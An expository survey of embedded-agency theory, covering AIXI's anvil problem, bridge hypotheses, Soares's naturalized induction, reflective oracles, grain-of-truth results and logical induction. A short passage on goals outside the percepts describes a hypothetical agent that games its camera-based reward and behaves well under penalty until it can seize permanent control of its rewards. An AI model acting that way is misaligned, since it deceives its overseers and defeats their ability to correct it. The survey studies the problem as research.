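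Experience makes AIXI more confident that it will survive, whether or not it is safe. Suppose two hypotheses start with equal weight and differ only in that one adds a 10% chance of death at every step. After 50 steps, the dangerous hypothesis has only about 0.5% of their combined weight, because every percept the agent receives is evidence that it is safe. Martin and colleagues conclude that AIXI learns that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal, because it may still assign a high probability of death to actions it has never taken.

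AIXI can represent death by anvil, but the theory does not guarantee that it will give this possibility much weight before the anvil falls. A program that predicts an end to AIXI's percepts may need extra instructions to do so, and AIXI's own record never contains an example of such an end.

### Whether AIXI could learn to avoid the anvil

Specialists on AIXI replied to Bensinger that the agent doesn't need to know that it is a computer. The end of all percepts is hardly different from an endless black screen with the lowest possible reward, and the mixture contains programs that produce such a screen. AIXI might drop the anvil before learning that anvils are dangerous, but so might a child. AIXI can also handle tampering with the robot. If someone rewires it so that from step 718 the command for the left arm moves the right one, the result is another computable environment.

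They added that no one fully understands their own brain. People who believed in immaterial souls also stayed alive. But people feel pain, which teaches them to protect their bodies long before they learn any physiology, and those who cannot feel pain often injure themselves badly.

In Bensinger's essay, written as a dialogue, a defender of AIXI proposes something similar to pain. The trainers would lower the reward a little whenever AIXI started to lift an anvil. This would probably work for anvils, and AIXI would generalize from the lessons as it does from any data. The training would be less reliable for dangers unlike any the trainers had thought of.

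Damage to the computer itself is a harder case than damage to the arms. Suppose engineers put electrodes in the computer and change an action that AIXI is about to take. On the simplest reading of the theory, the history records the changed action, and AIXI continues as if someone else had briefly taken over its controls, without learning anything about the electrodes.

One variant of AIXI corrects this by ignoring the recorded actions and working out from its percepts which action it would have chosen at each past step. If it would have raised the left arm but the camera shows the right arm going up, it needs a hypothesis in which something in the world interferes with its actions. When the interference follows a computable rule, this variant provably earns exactly the reward that ordinary AIXI would earn if the interference were part of the environment. After some harmless experiments with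 electrodes, the variant could infer that a falling anvil would interfere with its actions permanently.

This is a good answer to the anvil problem as Bensinger posed it, although someone has to carry out the harmless experiments first. It's less clear how the repair would work in an approximation of AIXI. An approximation with more computing time than before would no longer make some of its past choices, and might mistake them for interference.

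Another specialist, who read Bensinger's drafts, found the philosophy good but doubted its practical importance, thinking it relevant only to an AIXI far more intelligent than people. That doubt may be right about anvils, which a robot's builders can guard against, but it is less convincing for limits on memory and computing time, which affect every real machine.

Wyeth and Hutter tested the most direct way of putting AIXI inside its world. Their "joint AIXI" applies the universal prior to the whole history, so a single program must account for both the agent's percepts and its actions. Researchers had usually assumed such an agent would fail, but nobody had proved it.

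Without Solomonoff's normalization, the joint mixture can fail on some sequences of actions, even when every percept simply copies the action before it. AIXI's ordinary mixture learns this environment. With normalization, the joint mixture learns to predict every deterministic environment, whatever the actions are. Both results follow from work by Lattimore and colleagues on selected bits. The action sequences that cause the failure are incomputable, and joint AIXI might never choose one, so nobody knows whether it would behave well.

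### Bridge hypotheses

Bensinger proposed that an agent also needs bridge hypotheses, which link physical states to the agent's percepts. For Cai, the imaginary agent in *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, "black tiles look cyan" is a bridge hypothesis, and the law by which the tiles change is a physical hypothesis. A simpler physical law may need a more complicated bridge hypothesis, as it did for Cai.

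The agent's prior has to count the complexity of both the law and the bridge. Suppose one explanation needs 40 bits for the law and 5 for the bridge, and another needs 25 for the law and 12 for the bridge. The totals are 45 and 37 bits, so the second explanation gets 2^8, or 256, times the weight of the first.

Leaving out either part leads to absurd conclusions. If the agent doesn't penalize complex bridges, it could conclude that the whole universe is a single apricot, with a separate rule connecting each atom to some complex experience. If it accepts only the simplest bridges, it will conclude that the world consists of objects shaped like its own mental states.

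Solomonoff's programs already contain bridges of a sort, since a program that simulates physics must also locate the agent's sensor. But they lack a bridge to the agent's own thinking. Bensinger describes an agent that can sense how much memory it is using. The reading is evidence that the universe contains a copy of the agent with at least that much memory. AIXI could receive the same reading as a percept, but it has no hypothesis in which AIXI is the machine with that memory.

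The designers could build in a fixed bridge rule instead of letting the agent learn one. Bensinger objects that the designers are not certain how the agent's percepts arise from physics, and that a fixed rule may become false when the hardware changes.

A commenter on another of his essays, *Solomonoff Cartesianism*, doubts that bridge hypotheses are necessary. An agent with a general way to handle uncertainty about which universes contain its decision algorithm could ask what would happen in those universes if the algorithm gave a certain output. This avoids talk of percepts and physical states, but it requires a way to tell which physical processes run a given algorithm, which seems to be much the same problem.

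### Soares's three questions

Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, set aside the question of how an embedded agent should work and asked what problem it has to solve. Soares wrote the paper at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization in Berkeley. It first restates Solomonoff's problem as a set of environments, a score for each environment and a distribution over the environments. The set contains all Turing machines that print bits, and the total score of a predictor A is

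SI(A) = Σ 2^−|M| S(A, M).

Here |M| is the number of bits needed to specify the machine M. S(A, M) is the negative of A's total log loss on the bits M prints, so a score nearer to zero is better. Solomonoff induction is the idealized way to get a high total.

The corresponding problem for an embedded agent is called naturalized induction. Soares argues that nobody can yet write down its formula because all three parts become unclear.

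Almost no Turing machines contain the agent, so it would be strange to use all of them as test environments. The natural choice is the set of machines that do contain it, but there is no accepted definition of what it means for a machine to contain an algorithm. The set must also include the real world. Present-day physics seems computable to any finite precision, but physicists once thought the world was Newtonian, and an ideal learner should cope if current physics turns out to be wrong too.

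Unlike Solomonoff's predictor, which can only predict, an embedded agent can also build a new sensor or make its surroundings easier to predict. This makes log loss alone a poor score, because the agent could do very well by covering its camera and predicting darkness. The environment can also change the agent, and the boundary between them may move.

The distribution that weights the environments should favour simple worlds, as Solomonoff's does. But defining simplicity requires knowing what kind of object a possible world is, which is the same question that arises in choosing the set of environments.

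Soares thinks Orseau and Ring's definition does not fill these gaps, because someone has to supply ρ, and ρ already contains beliefs about the environment. A theory of induction should explain where those beliefs come from.

### A predictor too big for its own hypotheses

Soares shows that if Solomonoff's predictor is made to fit inside a world in an obvious way, by limiting the programs it considers, it gives that world a probability of zero. Suppose the predictor considers only programs of up to l bits that run for at most t steps per turn, where a turn is the time between one percept and the next. The predictor has to run all these programs, so it needs more than t steps per turn itself. The world that contains it must carry out those steps too, so this world also needs more than t steps per turn and is not among the programs the predictor considers.

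For example, there are up to about a million programs of at most 20 bits. If each program can run for up to 1,000 steps, the predictor may need about a billion steps per turn. Raising the limit to a billion steps doesn't help, because the predictor may then need 10^15. AIXItl has the same difficulty.

The argument rules out only an exact simulation of the world. A fast program may still produce the same percepts as a world that is slow to simulate. If the robot sees only a lamp that goes on and off every second, a very short program predicts it perfectly, however complicated the rest of the world is. Other programs can treat the complicated parts as random. The mixture's total loss still exceeds that of the best program it considers by at most a constant. This bound is enough for an agent that only has to predict its percepts, but not for one that needs to know about the world behind them.

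Soares concludes that an embedded agent must reason about environments it cannot compute. This requires a theory of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the results of calculations one has not carried out. No satisfactory theory existed in 2015.

### The Heating Up game

Soares uses a game to illustrate a further problem that arises when the agent acts. The agent faces a box of ten prizes. Action P takes one prize. Action X cracks the box open and takes all ten, but to perform it the agent must reverse a hash, a scrambled code that takes an enormous amount of computation to undo. The box contains a thermometer, and if the agent gives off too much heat, the box destroys all the prizes.

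| Action | Reward if the agent stays cool | Reward if it overheats |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 |
| X | 10 | 0 |

Two programs might both choose P. One does so at once and gets a reward of 1. The other spends an hour trying to reverse the hash before giving up and choosing P, but by then it has overheated and gets nothing. The two programs are indistinguishable in AIXI's framework because the environment receives only the action, not the computation that led to it. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence therefore includes no environment that matches this game. If the thermometer were sensitive enough, a machine running AIXItl would do badly because it carries out the same huge calculation before every action.

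The game has a real counterpart, since computers produce heat, use electricity and take time, and an agent may have to decide how long to think. A designer could add the temperature to the agent's percepts, and the agent could learn that some of its actions come with heat. It would still need a way to compare different amounts of thinking before doing the thinking.

Soares also asks what it means to say that an agent could have acted differently. AIXI compares actions by feeding each one to its hypotheses as an input, but an embedded agent has no such input. If the agent and its world are both deterministic, only one action is consistent with the laws of that world. Asking what would have happened after another action means asking about a world in which part of a machine outputs something it does not. Soares notes that the theory of such counterfactuals is still poorly developed.

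### Goals outside the percepts

Even with a clean boundary between agent and environment, most human goals are about the world, not anyone's percepts. Soares imagines an agent with a video camera that gets a reward whenever smiling faces appear on its screen. A capable agent would put a photograph of smiling faces in front of the camera and keep it there. If its programmers penalized such tricks, it might behave well until it could take permanent control of the rewards.

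Better sensors only make the trick harder, and designers cannot foresee every trick. In an experiment Soares cites, an evolutionary search for an oscillating circuit produced one that used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers.

The alternative is to score what happens in the world. Suppose the goal is to produce diamond, measured by counting carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms over time. AIXI's hypotheses are programs with no labels showing where they represent atoms, so someone has to find the atoms in each program's internal state. If a program describes quantum fields, it may contain nothing that corresponds exactly to an atom. Soares calls this the problem of ontology identification, where an ontology is a scheme of what kinds of things exist. Rathmanner and Hutter's view that good decisions need only good predictions does not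 solve it, because two programs can predict the same percepts but represent different amounts of diamond.

### Worlds bigger than the agent

In their 2019 survey, Demski and Garrabrant grouped these difficulties under the name "embedded agency". An embedded agent is not given its environment as a function that turns actions into results, which is why the Heating Up game is hard to describe. Its models have to fit inside the world they describe. Demski and Garrabrant also stress that such an agent consists of parts, which can change and can work against one another. For example, an agent might write a program to search for plans, and the program might favour plans that serve some other purpose. The survey is informal and describes these problems without solving them.

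A related idea has since appeared in research on continual learning, which studies machines that never stop learning. Javed and Sutton's (2024) big world hypothesis is that the world is bigger than the agent. Such an agent may be too small to learn the best fixed behaviour, so it should keep adjusting to what it is currently experiencing. Researchers had usually modelled this limit by artificially capping the agent's memory or computing time.

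In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) instead derive the limit from the agent's place in the world. Their worlds can run any program, and each part of the world changes according to its immediate surroundings. In the Game of Life, for example, a square's next state depends on that square and its 8 neighbours, and its state two steps from now depends on that square and the 24 around it.

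The agent is a machine that occupies a finite region of such a world, with some cells for input, some for output and some for its internal state. Lewandowski and colleagues proved that, if the rest of the world can affect the internal state only through the input cells, the agent is in the usual position of a learning agent, receiving partial observations of an environment with infinitely many possible states. But its memory is finite. A deterministic agent with 10 bits of internal state and a constant input must repeat itself within 1,024 steps, so it cannot produce every sequence of outputs.

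This gives a fairly precise answer to Soares's question about which environments to consider. For the score, Lewandowski and colleagues propose a quantity called interactivity:

interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour).

K is Kolmogorov complexity, and the second term is the length of the shortest program that produces the future behaviour when given the past behaviour. Behaviour includes inputs and outputs. A high score requires a future that is complex on its own but predictable from the past. An agent that will only see and print zeros scores about zero because its future is simple. An agent whose next 1,000 bits are fresh coin flips also scores about zero, because the past does not help to predict them.

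Lewandowski and colleagues suggest that interactivity measures an agent's ability to keep adapting, though they admit this is speculative. But an agent that repeats one block of 1,000 random-looking bits forever scores about 1,000 over the next block, even though it could produce the bits from a fixed table without learning anything.

Their practical version of the measure avoids this problem. The score is the squared prediction error of a copy that has stopped learning, minus that of the predictor that keeps learning. If the copy is off by 1.0 on some step and the learning predictor by 0.2, that step adds 0.96. An agent that stops learning scores zero. Lewandowski and colleagues proved that such an agent is never optimal, but this is largely because the score rewards learning for its own sake. An agent with an ordinary goal might do best to learn a simple task once and then stop.

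In their experiment, the agent observed only its own outputs. A neural network produced the outputs, and a simple linear predictor was trained to predict them. Networks with the usual nonlinear units soon lost their interactivity and produced outputs with no predictable structure. Deep networks with only linear units kept theirs by producing a slowly changing wave, which the predictor could follow only by continuing to learn. Adding layers to these networks raised the score considerably, and making them wider raised it slightly. Because the agent had no outside world to predict, the experiment tested whether a network can keep learning, but not how well an embedded agent can learn about a world larger than itself.

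## Reflective oracles and agents that predict themselves, from 2015

AIXI is harder to compute than any environment in its hypothesis class, so its mixture assigns zero probability to a world that contains a second AIXI. The convergence theorems do not apply in such a world, and the two agents may never learn to predict each other.

Adding the missing agent to the class does not solve the problem. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, describe two agents that learn about each other. If the first agent's best policy is missing from the second agent's class, adding it changes the second agent's predictions and therefore that agent's best policy, which may now be missing from the first agent's class. Adding that policy changes the first agent, and so on without end. A solution needs a class that already contains the best policies of the agents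 that use it.

### The grain-of-truth problem

Game theorists encountered this difficulty first. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only her own. In an approximate equilibrium, a player could gain at most a small amount ε by changing only her own strategy.

In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed how players could reach an approximate equilibrium by learning. The players repeat a game forever, see one another's moves and know their own payoffs. Each has a prior over the others' strategies, updates it by Bayes' rule and plays the best strategy given her beliefs. If every prior gives positive probability to the strategies the others use (a grain of truth), the players eventually behave almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium. The condition is hard to meet because the others are also choosing the best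 strategies given their own beliefs. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that same class.

Kalai and Lehrer gave a small example based on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The table shows one player's reward in each round, with typical numbers.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | 2 | 0 |
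| She defects | 3 | 1 |

Every strategy in their class either cooperates forever or cooperates through a chosen round and then defects for good. If the other player defects earlier, the strategy switches to permanent defection in the next round. Suppose a player knows that her opponent will cooperate through round 5 and then defect. Over rounds 4 to 6 she earns 5 in total if she first defects in round 4, 6 if she waits until round 5, and 5 if she waits until round 6. Her best plan is to cooperate through round 4 and then defect, which is also a strategy in the class. Whatever she believes about her opponent's chosen round, the class contains a best plan for her.

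In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) note that the property fails if the class also includes tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. A player who has defected might now cooperate again to find out whether her opponent will forgive her, but no strategy in the enlarged class does that.

### An oracle that answers questions about its own users

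In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) studied the problem in a game called matching pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are programs that know each other's code. If each runs the other's code to see what it will choose, neither ever finishes.

Computability theorists study imaginary devices called oracles, which answer questions no program can settle. A halting oracle, for example, answers whether a given program ever stops. A player with a halting oracle could predict any ordinary program, but could not always predict another player that also has the oracle.

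A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. Each question specifies a program, an input and a number p between 0 and 1, and asks whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is less. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, or choose between them at random with any odds.

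This freedom in the borderline case avoids the usual paradox. For example, a program might ask the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no.

| Probability that the oracle answers yes | Probability that the program outputs 1 | Answer that the rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | always no |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | always no |
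| 0.5 | 0.5 | either |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | always yes |
| 0 | 1 | always yes |

Only the middle row is consistent, so the oracle must answer yes or no with equal probability. The program can contradict any single answer without making these probabilities inconsistent. If the program asked about 0.3 instead of 1/2, the oracle would answer yes with probability 0.7, and the program would output 1 with probability exactly 0.3. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that one oracle can follow the rule for all such programs at once.

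Some programs can fail to produce an output, so their probabilities of outputting 0 and 1 add up to less than one. In the version that Leike and colleagues use, the oracle may assign the missing probability to 0, to 1, or partly to each, so that the total is one. An agent can estimate the resulting probability of a 1 by asking the oracle whether it is above 1/2, then above 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on. Ten questions narrow the value to an interval of width 1/1,024, and the agent never has to run the program.

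An agent can choose between two actions by asking the oracle one question. Suppose the agent expects a reward of 0.7 from action 1 and 0.4 from action 0, on a scale from 0 to 1. Fallenstein and colleagues define a program that outputs 1 with probability (0.7 − 0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.65. The agent asks whether this probability is greater than 1/2 and takes action 1 if the answer is yes. If the two actions are equally good, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may answer at random, which doesn't lower the agent's expected reward.

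In matching pennies, this method makes both players randomize. Suppose the second player chose heads with probability 0.6. The first player would then always choose heads, so the second would do better by always choosing tails, which contradicts the 0.6. The only consistent answers make both players choose heads half the time, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

Fallenstein and colleagues proved that players who choose in this way always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium of a game comes from some reflective oracle. If two drivers have to pick the same side of the road, then with one oracle both drive on the left, and with another both drive on the right. The oracle the players share determines which equilibrium they play, so they don't have to work it out themselves.

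### An agent that belongs to its own hypothesis class

Leike and colleagues used reflective oracles to give the first general solution to the grain-of-truth problem. Their hypothesis class contains every environment that a program with access to the oracle can generate, including all the computable ones. They proved that programs with the oracle can calculate a mixture over this class and choose the best action in any environment in it. The best agent for the mixture is therefore also a program with the oracle. A computable world that contains several such agents belongs to the class, so each agent can learn to predict the others.

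The original proof that reflective oracles exist gave no way to find one. Leike and colleagues described a search that does:

1. List all possible questions in a fixed order.
2. At stage k, give each of the first k questions a provisional probability of yes, as a multiple of 1/2^k.
3. Check these values by running the programs for k steps.
4. If no choice of values at the next stage is consistent with the current ones, go back and change them.

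Each stage has finitely many options, so the search returns to it only finitely often and the values converge. The oracle and agents that use it are therefore limit-computable. Wyeth and Hutter point out that nobody has shown that AIXI itself is limit-computable, unless it accepts actions that are only nearly optimal.

A reflective oracle answers questions about what programs output, but it cannot serve as a halting oracle. If it could, a program could use it to calculate the oracle's probabilities exactly. The program could then find the oracle's answer about its own output and do the opposite with certainty, which no reflective oracle allows.

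### What the players learn

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, found that the 2016 paper had not fully solved Kalai and Lehrer's version of the problem, and completed the proof. They constructed a mixture strategy that belongs to the reflective class and dominates every strategy in it. If the players know the game, repeat it forever and use this mixture as their prior over one another's strategies, then with probability 1 they eventually play almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium.

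This is surprising for matching pennies, where the equilibrium requires random play. A Bayesian player randomizes only if two actions have exactly the same value to her. Dean Foster and Peyton Young had argued in 2001 that such players cannot converge. With tiny random changes to the payoffs, exact ties have probability zero, and players who do not randomize are either unpredictable to each other or open to exploitation. Wyeth and colleagues answer that their class does not allow changes by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle also assigns the missing probability of programs that stall, and it can do this in a way that makes two values exactly equal. The theorem therefore holds, but the random play depends heavily on the oracle.

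John Nachbar had proved another impossibility result, which assumes, among other things, that for every random strategy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic strategy that always makes moves the random one was reasonably likely to make. This assumption fails for the reflective class, which contains a strategy that, at step t, queries the oracle for which of two moves program number t is more likely to make, and makes the other. Every deterministic program has a number, so each one makes a different move from this strategy at some step.

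Players who do not know the game may never reach an equilibrium, even with a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues give an example in which the first player in matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails forever and the second always plays heads. The first wins two of every three rounds but could win them all by always playing heads. The second could win every round by repeating tails, tails, heads. Neither changes, because each has a dogmatic prior under which any change will almost certainly bring a reward of 0 forever.

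More exploration solves this problem. An agent that uses Thompson sampling draws one environment at random from its posterior, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. Leike and colleagues proved that if all the agents do this, the probability that each agent's policy is within ε of its best response approaches 1. The theorem covers every computable game, and the agents need not know at the start that other agents exist. It doesn't establish how fast this happens, and "best" means the best still possible after any damage done by exploration.

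### Predicting one's own actions

An agent whose world model includes itself has to predict its own actions. Joint AIXI, the variant that Wyeth and Hutter tested, tries to do this without an oracle. If it isn't normalized, it can fail even when each percept is a copy of the previous action.

AIXI's mixture contains a copying program with a fixed weight. This program takes actions as inputs, so it predicts every percept correctly whatever the agent does. In the joint mixture, a program must also generate the actions, and it loses weight when it predicts them badly. For some infinite sequences of actions, the probability that the joint mixture gives to the whole sequence of correct percepts falls to zero. The joint mixture therefore does not dominate AIXI's.

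Normalization repairs this for deterministic environments. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the repair extends to environments with chance, but nobody has settled the question.

They also describe a compromise that keeps the joint hypotheses but updates their weights only by how well they predict the percepts. This mixture dominates both the joint mixture and AIXI's, so its total loss on the percepts is at most a constant more than either's.

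Both the failure and the repair concern the worst possible sequence of actions. Joint AIXI's actions are harder to compute than any hypothesis in its mixture, so Wyeth and Hutter found no useful guarantee about them and treated them as if an adversary had chosen them. An agent with a reflective oracle does not need this assumption, because its actions come from a program in its own class.

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, has one mixture over environments and another over its own possible policies. It takes the action with the highest expected reward, assuming it will then behave as it predicts. Suppose a door on the right leads to a reward of 0.6, and a door on the left leads to a room with two buttons, one worth 1 and the other worth 0. If the agent expects to press either button with equal probability, the left door is worth 0.5 and it goes right. If it has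 learned elsewhere that it always presses the better button, the left door is worth 1 and it goes left. Self-prediction can therefore replace a long search through future actions.

Catt and colleagues gave conditions under which Self-AIXI comes to behave like AIXI. One condition is that its policy belongs to its own class of policies, but they did not construct such a class. Wyeth and colleagues constructed one with a reflective oracle. They left open another condition, which concerns the agent's predictions in situations its policy never reaches. In the example, an agent that always goes right never observes which button it would press.

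### Hypotheses about whole universes

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world, whereas Meulemans and colleagues combine them. Each of their hypotheses is a universe that generates both the agent's actions and its percepts, and the agent uses both to update the weights of the hypotheses.

Ortega had warned that an agent should not learn from its own actions, because after pulling a lever it would favour any hypothesis that predicted the pull. Meulemans and colleagues argue that such learning makes sense when the world contains similar agents. Two AI systems built from the same model will probably act alike, so each one's action is evidence about what the other will do.

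Consider a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with the rewards given above. An agent thinks that the other player will make the same choice as itself with probability m. Its expected rewards are

- 2m if it cooperates, and
- m + 3(1 − m) = 3 − 2m if it defects.

Cooperation is better when m is greater than 3/4. Against an exact copy, m is 1, so cooperation earns 2 and defection earns 1.

Philosophers call this reasoning evidential decision theory, because it treats an action as evidence about the world. Causal decision theory counts only what the action causes, and under it the agent should defect, because its choice has no effect on the other player's and defecting earns one more whatever the other player does. Cooperation is easiest to defend for exact copies in identical situations, since two copies of a deterministic program cannot choose differently. For agents that are only similar,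 the answer depends on m, which the agent must take from its prior until it has relevant data.

The universal prior favours universes with similar agents. Suppose a program for one agent takes 1,000 bits. If a universe contains two copies of that agent, describing both takes only a few more bits, to run the program twice. If the second agent is unrelated but has a program of the same length, describing the pair takes about 2,000 bits. Meulemans and colleagues proved that the universal prior always connects an agent's policy with its environment. This follows from program length alone and is not evidence that real agents are alike.

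The connection can speed up learning. In a universe with prior weight w, the agent's expected total log loss exceeds the unavoidable minimum by at most log₂(1/w) bits. Suppose w is 1/8, the universes that share its policy have a total weight of 1/4, and so do the universes that share its environment. Joint beliefs then give a bound of 3 bits. An agent with separate beliefs about policy and environment gives this universe a weight of 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, so its bound is 4 bits. Separate beliefs may give the better bound in universes whose agents differ from one another, but joint beliefs never do worse when averaged over the joint prior.

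If the agent's mixture dominates the true universe, its predictions of the whole future, including its own actions, converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. Meulemans and colleagues proved that in repeated games such agents approach a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs and those beliefs match what happens. The beliefs may still be wrong about moves the agent never makes. The framework therefore allows cooperation but does not guarantee it, because two agents could go on defecting if each wrongly believes that its own cooperation would be met with defection.

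These results require a grain of truth, which Meulemans and colleagues obtain in two ways. The first extends reflective oracles to whole universes. The second introduces the reflective universal inductor, which programs in the mixture can query about the mixture's own predictions. This allows the mixture to predict agents that use the mixture to predict.

| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
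|---|---|---|
| Questions concern | The output of any program that uses the oracle | The next bit according to one universal mixture |
| Missing probability of programs that stall | The oracle may assign it to any output | It stays out of the mixture, as in Solomonoff's theory |
| Agents' priors | May differ | All the same |
| Questions per output bit | No limit | A limit that the program must set before it asks any |
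| Planning | Any number of steps ahead | A fixed number of steps ahead |

An agent that plans k steps ahead uses its self-model to estimate the reward from later steps. Once the self-model has learned that the agent plans k steps ahead, the plan in effect covers 2k steps, and the process repeats. Under further assumptions, the agent's behaviour approaches that of an agent that plans without limit.

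### A shared oracle and unlimited computation

The results about several agents with reflective oracles assume that all the agents use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for real players. In the driving example, a player whose oracle favours the left would collide with one whose oracle favours the right. They suggest that the assumption might suit members of a common culture, or the parts of a single mind. The assumption is less of a problem for a single agent, which can use one oracle to predict both itself and its world. The agent can still learn a computable world that doesn't use an oracle, because the class of worlds it considers includes every computable one.

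Nobody could run these agents exactly, because the oracle is only limit-computable. Stage 10 of the search for it covers only the first ten questions, but already has more than 10^30 possible sets of values. Two agents that stopped the search at different points might also get different answers, and would then no longer share an oracle.

Wyeth and Hutter consider the reflective version of AIXI an excellent approach to embedded agency, but they call its unlimited computation a serious limitation. For instance, it is unclear how such an agent would treat a chance to improve itself, since a faster computer would not help it.

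Thinking also has no side effects in these models, so they don't cover Soares's Heating Up game, where an agent loses its prizes if it thinks too hard. The equilibrium results of Meulemans and colleagues assume that each agent always carries out the policy it has calculated. One of the hypotheses could describe a universe in which a falling anvil damages the agent and makes it act strangely, but the results would not apply if that universe were the real one.

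## Learning when no hypothesis is exactly true, from 2016

Unlike an agent with a reflective oracle, a real computer or brain usually cannot compute any hypothesis that describes its world exactly. Two lines of research address what good learning means in that position. Logical induction, from 2016, deals with agents that cannot finish the calculations their beliefs depend on. Infra-Bayesianism, from 2020, deals with agents that know some regularities of their world but have no usable description of the rest.

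### Uncertainty about calculations

In 2015 Soares listed a theory of logical uncertainty among the things an embedded agent would need. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a partial one. It illustrates logical uncertainty with a computer whose program we know. We may be unsure of the computer's output because its input depends on a coin toss we did not see, and then we can find out only by looking at the coin. But we may also be unsure because the program works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even and we have not done the calculation. This second uncertainty is logical, and we can resolve it just by thinking.

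Probability theory does not allow the second kind of uncertainty. Its rules require that if A implies B, B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7, so an agent that obeys the rules must be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. Philosophers usually defend the rules by arguing that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money, called a Dutch book. But a bookmaker who knows a mathematical fact can do this to anyone who doesn't know it, so this standard also requires agents to know all of mathematics.

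An agent could instead rely only on what it has proved. *Math for AI safety* (2026) discusses FairBot, a program that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. FairBot considers only whether it finds a proof within its time limit, so it treats a very likely but unproved statement the same as an unlikely one.

### A market in mathematical statements

Garrabrant and colleagues treat an agent's probabilities as prices. Each day the agent sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence of a formal language. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if false, so a price of 75 cents means a probability of 75%. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved sentences. Traders buy and sell shares, and the agent must accept every trade at its own prices.

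A trader is a program that decides each day what to order, given the prices. It is efficiently computable if the time it needs on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Its possible gains and losses are calculated by valuing its shares under every assignment of true and false that the list of theorems does not yet rule out. The trader exploits the agent if its possible losses never exceed some fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. An agent is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader can exploit it.

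For example, suppose the agent always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem prover proves the sentence on day 10, the trader never has more than $5 at risk. By day 1,000 the trader has paid $500 for shares worth $1,000. Its profit keeps growing by 50 cents a day, so this agent is not a logical inductor.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose shares in two sentences cost 20 and 30 cents, and the theorem prover shows that at least one of the sentences is true. Ten shares of each cost $5 in total and are worth at least $10, even if the axioms don't determine which sentence is true.

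The traders' orders depend on the prices, and the agent has to set prices with those orders in mind, which could lead to a paradox. Consider a sentence that is true exactly if its own price today is below 50 cents. If a trader buys whenever the price is below 50 cents and sells otherwise, no price would stop it from trading. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require orders to change continuously with prices. A trader that buys at 40 cents and sells at 60 must then have a price in between at which it does neither. A logical inductor's price for such sentences approaches 50 cents, much as a reflective oracle answers yes half the time to a program built to contradict it.

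### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues gave a computable algorithm that meets the criterion. On day n it works as follows:

1. Take the first n traders from a list of all the efficiently computable ones.
2. Make copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and shrink any order that could lose more than the copy's budget.
3. Combine all the copies into one large trader, scaling the orders of trader number k with budget b by 2^−(k+b).
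4. Search for prices at which the large trader can gain at most 2^−n dollars that day, whatever the truth turns out to be.

Such prices always exist. Suppose an adjustment raises the price of every sentence the large trader would buy and lowers the price of every sentence it would sell, keeping all prices between $0 and $1. Because the trader's orders vary continuously with prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it cannot profit. The algorithm tries combinations of fractions as prices until it finds one close enough to such a set.

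The large trader's total gain can never exceed $1, the sum of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …. Suppose trader 3 could make unlimited profits on a budget of $5. The algorithm scales trader 3's orders by 1/256, and all the other copies together can lose at most $2. Once trader 3 had made $1,000, the large trader would have gained at least $1.90, which is impossible.

The construction resembles Solomonoff's mixture, with traders in place of hypotheses, but a trader doesn't have to predict anything. If a sentence and its negation together cost 90 cents, a trader can buy both and gain 10 cents without knowing what the sentence means. Each trader can therefore correct one small inconsistency in the agent's beliefs.

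### Learning about the digits of π

A logical inductor learns to assign high probability to theorems before anyone proves them. If a computer can quickly write down a sequence of theorems, one for each day, then the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1 as n grows, however long the proofs are. For example, a program might always output 0, 1 or 2 but take ten times longer on each new input. For large n, the inductor assigns a probability near 1 by day n to the nth output being one of these three numbers, although the theorem prover may need 10^n days to confirm it. If the price were below 95 cents on infinitely many days, a trader could buy a share, wait for the proof, make a profit of at least 5 cents and start again.

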